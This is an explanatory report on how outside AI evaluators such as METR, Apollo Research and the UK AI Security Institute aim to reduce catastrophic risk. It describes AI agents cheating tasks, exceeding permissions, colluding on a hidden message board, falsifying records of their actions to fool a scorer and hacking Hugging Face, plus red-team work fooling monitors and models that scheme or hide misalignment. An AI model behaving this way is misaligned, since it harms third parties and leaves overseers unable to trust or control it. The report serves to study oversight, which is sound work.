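# How third-party AI evaluators expect to reduce catastrophic risk: METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

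## What outside evaluators do and how their work could reduce risk

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside an AI company test and review the systems it builds. These systems are the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train and release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) traces the company's use of outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. By the end of 2026, outsiders were testing finished models and also reading developers' safety arguments, attacking their internal safeguards, investigating accidents and working inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

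Test results can help prevent a disaster only if somebody acts on them. An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its work leads to the outcome it wants. For an evaluator worried about catastrophe, that outcome might be that no terrorist builds a pathogen with a model's help, or that AI systems never escape the control of the people who run them. A usable theory of change has to explain who learns what from the evaluator's work, and why those people would then behave differently.

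### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its main concern is whether developers "are on track to lose control of" AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It relies on donations and refuses funding from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models.

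Apollo Research started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a younger project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). *About Apollo* gives the main worry as scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing to comply.

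The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. That month, a minister told Parliament that the institute focuses on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It also studies whether AI systems could evade human control. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

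Several smaller or less central organisations work alongside these three. The UK institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* covers it under its earlier name. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes Redwood Research as a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI systems, Transluce as an AI research nonprofit, and SecureBio as a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology. Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models, and Irregular is a security company that assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. The consulting firm Accenture owns Faculty, an AI business.

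### Evaluations and audits, capability and propensity

An evaluation is a structured assessment of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, to measure a model's capability for computer intrusion, an evaluator tells it to break into a practice network and counts how often it succeeds. To measure its propensity for intrusion, the evaluator might give it an ordinary office task, leave somebody else's password in a nearby file, and watch whether the model uses the password without being asked.

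Tests of what a model can do and tests of what it is inclined to do support different conclusions. If a model cannot break into a network even when strongly encouraged to, its inclination to do so hardly matters. Once it can, the argument for its safety has to rest on its inclinations or on barriers that would stop it. METR's research has moved in the same direction, concentrating for years on what agents can do and more recently turning to whether they might take actions no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Developers also respond differently to the two kinds of result. According to NPR, a strong result on hacking or biology may lead a company to make the model decline certain requests from the general public, while a finding of bad behaviour may lead it to disclose the behaviour or postpone a release.

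An audit is a more formal assessment, made against a stated standard, and it ends in a conclusion that others may rely on, as a lender relies on an accountant's opinion of a firm's books. Little of the work in this field meets that description. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's then director and its chief technology officer, denied that its tests were "government safety certificates" and added that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work with developers "informal" and noted that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

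Much of what is missing is a standard. Several evaluators have adopted one called AEF-1, but it governs the conditions under which they work, including conflicts of interest, and does not set how safe a model must be. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for assessments inside a company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even official documents use "auditor" and "evaluator" loosely. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", wording that allows either. The difference matters to readers of the result, because an auditor judges whether the company met the standard, while an evaluator may only report a measurement and leave readers to decide what it implies.

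### Five kinds of work

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the pre-deployment test, which evaluators run before a developer releases a model to the public. Ilott and Leung describe three methods. Automated benchmarks give a quick measure of a model's abilities from its answers to hundreds of questions. Experts on a particular threat then test the model in depth with realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, researchers measure whether the model helps novices or students complete a potentially harmful task.

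Evaluators need more for such a test than the product that customers will see. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing, testers who use a model without its safety measures can see its underlying abilities, and testers who read its reasoning may catch it deliberately underperforming, which its answers alone might not reveal. Time is the usual constraint. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

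In other assessments, an outside evaluator reviews a developer's risk report, which is the developer's written case about how much danger its models pose and why. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of it in March 2026. For a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

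Outside evaluators can also review a developer's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. OpenAI ran the experiment itself because few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to do so, but it asked external assessors to criticise the procedure. It changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

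Adversarial tests of safeguards, often called red-teaming, target the barriers around a model rather than the model itself. These barriers include filters that should block dangerous answers and monitors that should flag an agent's suspicious actions. The tester looks for a way past them, as an attacker would. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later that year, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system. METR reports previously unknown vulnerabilities in both cases. Such findings are comparatively easy to act on, because an engineer can try to fix a specific flaw in a monitor. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and the UK institute with "concrete improvements in our systems" and mentions their work on safeguards against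 biological misuse. This is OpenAI's own account, though the company is well placed to know what it changed.

Outside evaluators sometimes investigate after harm has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher then spent six days in total at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. According to their account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the work did not cover earlier incidents from training or OpenAI's own investigation process. METR had outlined a much larger investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes. Investigators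 would need to spend weeks or months running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff.

Finally, in an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear during internal deployment, when a company uses a model in-house before releasing it. Many also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees were embedded at Anthropic by October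 2026. A six-person Apollo team began a four-month pilot at OpenAI in November.

The label covers rather different arrangements. Goodfire is also on OpenAI's list of embedded assessors, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi likens this to contract work for the company.

### From access to action

All five kinds of work rely on the same steps: the evaluator gets access to the model, documents or people that would reveal a problem, the test or review detects it, the evaluator states the finding fully, the finding reaches people who can act on it, and those people act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

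The parties differ on who needs to act on an evaluator's findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are developers, values outside assessment because it may help to confirm safety claims and supplement the companies' expertise. The UK institute wants to give governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene. METR addresses the public as well as governments and companies, and speaks of early warnings. A finding that only the developer sees may therefore be enough to reduce risk on the Forum's view but not on METR's.

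Some arithmetic helps to show how the links interact. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw which its developer has overlooked. The numbers that follow are invented and estimate nothing about any real evaluator. Let the chance of adequate access be 0.8. Given access, let the chance of detection be 0.5; given detection, let the chance that a full statement reaches the right people be 0.7; and given that, let the chance that they act be 0.3. The chance that everything goes right is the product:

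0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084

So the flaw leads to action about one time in twelve, even though only the last link looks very weak. The table shows what happens when some of the links change.

| Invented case | Access | Detection | Full statement to the right people | Action | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.084 |
| Complete access | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.105 |
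| Action twice as likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.168 |
| First three links perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Full disclosure, at a cost in access | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Because the chances multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. But the chance of access, at 0.8, can rise by only a quarter before it reaches 1, while the chance of action, at 0.3, could more than triple. Even with flawless evaluators and unlimited access, the result could not exceed 0.3 if the people who receive the findings act on them that seldom. Evaluators should not necessarily put all their effort into getting people to act, though, because the last fifth of access may be easy to gain, and doubling a company's or a government's readiness to act may be very hard.

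The links also affect one another. Better access may improve detection, as it does when testers can read a model's reasoning. If complete access also raised detection from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall chance would be 0.147 instead of 0.105. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. In the last row of the table, an evaluator insists on publishing everything, some developers refuse access, and the overall chance falls slightly below where it began. The example is optimistic in assuming that action always works. If the remedy fixed the flaw only half the time, a chance of 0.084 would fall to 0.042.

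The chain also leaves out benefits that do not depend on catching a particular flaw. A developer that expects outside scrutiny may test more carefully beforehand, in which case the evaluator may find nothing because the developer has already fixed the problems. Evaluators can also improve testing methods. The UK institute made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, freely available, and other governments and some leading developers now use it. METR prototyped a scheme in which developers tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies that build on the idea. Finally, evaluators can supply evidence that a feared problem is absent. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not pursuing a very long-term goal when they game their tasks.

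An evaluation can also increase risk. If a test misses a flaw and the evaluator reports a clean result, the developer or a government may relax precautions that it would otherwise have kept.

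## METR: giving the public evidence about loss of control

METR thinks AI systems will probably eventually be able to do most of what people can do, from running a profitable business to developing new technologies. Humanity could then lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human goals. METR thinks this could happen unintentionally, even though most people don't want it. The people in charge might not foresee the danger, or some might foresee it but fail to coordinate with the rest. Once the danger was obvious, events might move too fast for anyone to respond. METR concludes that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce the risk.

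In a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's safety policy, METR's founder and chief executive Beth Barnes explained how she expects METR's work to help. The general aim is to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. She thinks a trustworthy expert organisation with few conflicts of interest is valuable just by existing, because it can advise the world and act as a counterweight to the AI companies. In her view, it should keep trying to determine how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and do whatever research it needs to continue doing so. It should also be "boring and neutral and straightforward", and explain rather than persuade.

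Barnes then gives three ways this could make a difference. Political willingness to act on AI may one day be much higher, and METR could help make the response better informed. Independent reviewers may find problems in a company's safety measures that the company has missed. METR may also make it more likely that companies disclose misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, and that someone analyses those incidents well.

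These hopes depend on different people. A company can fix a flaw in its monitoring system without the public hearing of it. METR can inform a future surge of political will only if voters and officials care, and it might work for years before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. A participant in the same discussion, who had favoured direct regulation since 2023, was "honestly confused" about METR's theory of impact. Most of the effort seemed to the commenter to go into measurements, and they could not see how these would make the world better, beyond a general belief that it helps when people understand what is going on.

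The commenter has a point. METR works mainly on getting access, detecting problems and stating them clearly, and leaves most of the action to others. Refusing to persuade probably helps METR keep the trust of people who disagree about AI policy, but it also reduces METR's influence over whether they act.

### From promised pauses to company-wide assessments

In 2023 METR had a more definite idea of who would act. That September it published its case for responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company would promise to delay development or release until it had the protections its model's capabilities required, and evaluators would measure those capabilities.

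Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on protections. He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. He explains in the discussion below the post that he hoped companies' policies would build a wide consensus on pausing under certain conditions, and that this consensus would make good regulation easier to pass. His earlier writing also allowed for escape clauses, for which METR suggested wording, that would let a company drop its commitments if a competitor that ignored them came close to building more capable models.

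Karnofsky now considers some of the founding hopes untenable because there has been much less political will to slow AI down for safety than he wanted. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy moved away from pausing unilaterally. Barnes remembers METR's broad theory as fairly constant, though she would not be surprised if she had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments. Another participant thought METR had substantially moved on from them at least a year earlier. The change is important because in the 2023 version a company would already have promised to take a particular step after a worrying test result, whereas in Barnes's 2026 version METR publishes the result and somebody still has to decide to act on it.

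METR's early tests also carried less authority than some observers assumed. In 2024 METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform the decision to release a model. OpenAI had not allowed the testers to train GPT-4 further and had not given them the final version. At that time METR's top priority was the science of evaluation. It wanted to design tests that a government, a company or another evaluator could run, and it did not think it had to become an auditor to succeed.

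By the following January METR was also questioning when the tests took place. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an agent used inside a company could sabotage research, recruit human supporters, or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers outside the company's control. Some of these risks could arise during training, and a test shortly before release comes too late to catch any of them. The post compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product. Barnes told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that produces a podcast, that she does not want an arbitrarily large gap between what companies have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen.

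METR's practice took longer to change. Two months after the January post, its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), submitted to the US government, still described evaluations of individual models such as GPT-4.5, typically before their release. In the autumn, its *Progress Report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each company "as an entity" and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Assessing whole companies makes sense for loss of control, because so much of the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as on the model.

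### The time horizon

Outside the field, METR is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a human expert. METR uses this measure because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. If a model solves 70% of the problems in a benchmark, a minister or a journalist learns little about what it could do in an office or a laboratory. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that measuring tasks by human time is the most useful framework for making such results intuitive.

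To calculate a model's time horizon, METR assembles tasks with checkable results, largely in software and machine learning, and times skilled people doing them. A task that takes them 30 minutes has a length of 30 minutes. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR records whether it succeeds at each. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a smooth, falling curve to the chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a 50% chance of success.

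A curve of this type, known as a logistic curve, has the form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of b. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and b equal to 1 has a 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore an hour, but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is more useful to a manager who wants dependable work, while the 50% horizon is more useful to somebody worried about computer intrusion, because an attacker who succeeds half the time is already dangerous.

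The number refers to how long the task would take a human, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. The model may need much less time than the human.

The time horizon is useful to decision-makers mainly because it measures successive models in the same unit, which shows a trend. In 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with roughly 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that. At that rate the horizon would reach four hours after another 14 months and 16 hours after 28. A government could use the trend to estimate when agents will manage a week's work, and prepare before then. The forecast may still be too high or too low. Cotra, who is closer to the data than almost anyone, made predictions about software engineering in January 2026 and by the next month thought them much too conservative.

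METR's tasks limit what anyone can infer from its time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, very few penalize a single mistake, few require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. An agent trying to escape its developer's control would face all of these difficulties at once, along with monitors and staff who might react, so a long time horizon does not show that a model could escape.

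METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. Most of the original ones take people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the leading models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, METR can't reliably estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR had this problem, among others, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

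### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first assessment of several companies together, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

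Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve it.

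METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what harmful actions the agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so a company could be safe because its agents are incompetent, well behaved or closely watched.

To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When agents could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. One benchmark requires them to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They did much worse when a task called for strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding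 of adversaries. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four runs. In a test more relevant to loss of control, METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to judge 32 strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, half of which were effective, and the models scored near chance.

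The evidence on motive came largely from 44 real incidents, which METR collected from public documents, private reports by companies and its own tests. METR rated how far each agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had tried to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, it was told to use a particular AI model, but the account had run out of credit. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, and found a free model online instead. An agent that behaves like this might take computing power without permission just to finish a task.

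METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment. This is reasonable, since a model may act differently in a staged scenario. But a collection of incidents is also limited, because it can include only behaviour that somebody noticed and does not show how often agents behave well.

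On opportunity, the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which gives monitors something to read. Monitors had caught many harmful actions, though their quality varied. The METR researcher who played a hostile model inside Anthropic to test its monitoring disabled or fooled some of the monitors with modest effort. According to 80,000 Hours, he still thought that a model which kept taking rogue actions would be caught within days, or weeks at most. As a human, he could also plan in private, and METR notes that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes.

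METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This second conclusion assumes that the company becomes suspicious and investigates. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

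METR considers the exercise an improvement on testing one model at a time, partly because broader access allowed it to put a limit on the risk with fewer caveats. The limit applies to four companies that chose to take part and could have withdrawn. METR also relies on explaining its findings, but has little control over how others retell them. 80,000 Hours introduced the report by stating that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity to pursue "their own independent goals". METR had written "plausibly", and most of its evidence about motive concerned agents cutting corners on tasks that people had given them.

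### The Hugging Face incident

Four months after the assessment window closed, agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

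OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and prove its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which unintentionally left many agents with no honest way to pass.

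OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. While looking for ways to cheat, some of them discovered that they could use a shared store of software packages to see other agents' activity and leave messages. On the evening of 8 July one agent set up what became the main message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They spent days trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI had not switched one on, and they could have passed by submitting the flags.

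The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents became able to run their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the following day.

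METR published its proposal for full investigations on 28 July. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, and it wants independent researchers to lead or at least review the work. The researchers would search training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also test whether parts of that data had produced the behaviour by seeing what happens when developers leave them out. Narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

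The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on the narrower type of inquiry. Its seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The table shows where the inquiry differs from METR's proposal.

| Point | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
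|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in force at the time | Included | Out of scope |
| Whether agents would have done something worse | Included | Out of scope |
| Causes in training | Included | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned remedies would work | Included | Out of scope |
| Running the models involved | All of them | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attack |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

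Within those bounds, the investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check for missing material, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts lacked small portions.

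The findings on collaboration were the most novel. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed parts of their work further down. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances to gather information for the rest, sometimes after a "recruiter" agent had pressured them. METR's time-horizon tasks could not have measured any of this because they never involve other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases and that this might explain the behaviour, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

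The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because the research into cheating seemed useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". There were exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quoted a passage in which one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to participate.

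At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. When agents explained their purpose, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler tampering that it had missed. In October METR therefore urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

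METR also found that the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The accepted explanation, which The Decoder had reported in July, was that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. A developer that only locked up the answers would therefore not remove the main motive.

The broad account of the message board is fairly secure because it rests on several kinds of evidence, but the percentages for what agents intended are less certain. The three investigators had six days and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for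 some time, and they often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that they had lied about their findings but was not confident that it would have detected such lies.

This case best fits Barnes's hope, one of three, that incidents will become public and be analysed well. METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both the findings and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident and similar patterns across the industry. Officials thus received a detailed independent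 account within three months of the attack, which they would probably not have had without an organisation like METR.

The public received this evidence because OpenAI gave the investigators access. One LessWrong reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, would have after a crash. METR agreed to the scope, but OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. METR could not examine the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which OpenAI said at a security conference had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

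## Apollo Research: detecting AI systems that work against their developers

As far as METR could tell, the agents that falsified records during the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they said so in their written reasoning. Apollo Research worries about a system that would deceive people without leaving such an explanation. According to Apollo's *Science of Scheming*, people can notice and correct an openly misaligned system. A sufficiently capable schemer would pass its evaluations and follow instructions whenever somebody was watching, while working towards outcomes its developers would reject.

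Such a system would also undermine tests for other dangers, since a model that hides its skill at hacking looks harmless in a test of hacking. Apollo Research therefore describes deception as a layer beneath other risks that can amplify and obscure them. Apollo's own tests are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a model in which they find nothing may be safe or may be good at scheming.

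### Where an auditor could intervene

In November 2023, about six months after its launch, Apollo Research published *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an unusually explicit account of how outside scrutiny might prevent a catastrophe. It describes the ways Apollo expected audits to help, along with eight assumptions and eight limits. Apollo used "audit" broadly at the time, to include evaluations and risk assessments, because standards for AI safety were still emerging.

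The account builds on a longer paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* traces an AI system's effects on the world back to their causes. The causal chain begins with institutions and rules, which shape how a developer designs a training run. The design determines the computing power and data used to train the system. Training gives the system an internal structure, which gives it capabilities and propensities. What the system does also depends on its "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Deployment plans and security largely determine these affordances.

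The framework distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances. A model that has the skill to browse the web but no internet connection has browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one. For a model that can browse but cannot add two six-digit numbers on its own, addition is a reachable capability because the model can find a calculator online.

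The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters. OpenAI's agents could not attack another company at the outset, but they were always capable of getting to a point where they could. An evaluator who had assessed only what the agents could do at the start would have underestimated them.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances. Public release is one such expansion, and giving an agent access to a company's internal code would be another. They also warn that a system might have dangerous affordances during training. More than a year later, METR also argued against waiting until public release to evaluate systems.

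The five kinds of audit apply to different parts of the chain.

| Audit | What auditors examine | How it should reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | Capabilities, propensities and, where methods allow, internal structure | Developers keep dangerous systems away from powerful affordances, researchers learn which alignment methods work, and governments get evidence |
| Training design | Data, computing power and plans for the training run | Developers avoid creating a dangerous system in the first place |
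| Deployment | Who will have access to the system, and what tools it will have | Developers do not knowingly give a system more affordances than is safe |
| Security | Defences against theft, misuse and escape | Systems do not gain affordances by accident or through an attack |
| Governance | How developers, regulators and auditors make decisions | Somebody finds and corrects faults in the institutions themselves |

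Strangers can run a model without the company's safeguards if the company publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them. A deployment audit should examine the decision to publish beforehand, and a security audit guards against theft.

Apollo also argues that outsiders should do some of this work because a company's own auditors may go easy on colleagues whose projects they would otherwise delay. Outsiders who work with several developers can also compare safety cultures and reuse their methods. In a comment to the US standards agency NIST, Apollo cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where investigators found problems with how much safety assurance the authorities had in effect delegated to manufacturers. Apollo expected audits to help whatever they found, for example by delaying deployment, which would give safety researchers more time.

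### From one attempt to many

In the 2023 document, Apollo's central argument is that good evaluations would give developers more than one attempt at alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Without such evaluations, a developer might unknowingly release a misaligned system and cause a catastrophe, so its first attempt would have to succeed. If the developer could 
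catch the misaligned system during training or before release, it would change its methods and try again. Apollo calls this converting alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. Researchers could then work on alignment as they do on most scientific and engineering problems, by trying something and measuring whether it helped.

The argument is sound as long as the test still detects misalignment after the developer has tried to remove it. The test may then miss scheming, because training meant to remove bad behaviour may instead teach a model to hide it.

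A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that a test catches every misaligned model that behaves badly in the open and misses every model that conceals its aims. The developer starts with an openly misaligned model and retrains it until it passes. Each round has a 60% chance of repairing the model, a 30% chance of leaving the problem visible and a 10% chance of teaching concealment. The chance that the model which finally passes is a schemer is:

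0.1 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 1/7, or about 14%

Allowing more attempts does not lower this figure, because the developer stops as soon as the model passes the test. If each round has a 40% chance of repairing a more capable model and a 30% chance of teaching it to hide its misalignment, the chance that the final model is still misaligned is 3/7, or about 43%. That is still better than releasing the original model, which was certainly misaligned. But the advantage could disappear if the developer gives the model more power because it passed.

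Apollo had already warned in 2023 that the models that pass every test may be the ones most competent at deception, and that auditing would fail if a sudden jump in capabilities produced systems able to fool every technique at once. The many-attempts argument therefore works best if models scheme clumsily before they scheme well, and if evaluators catch them while they are still clumsy.

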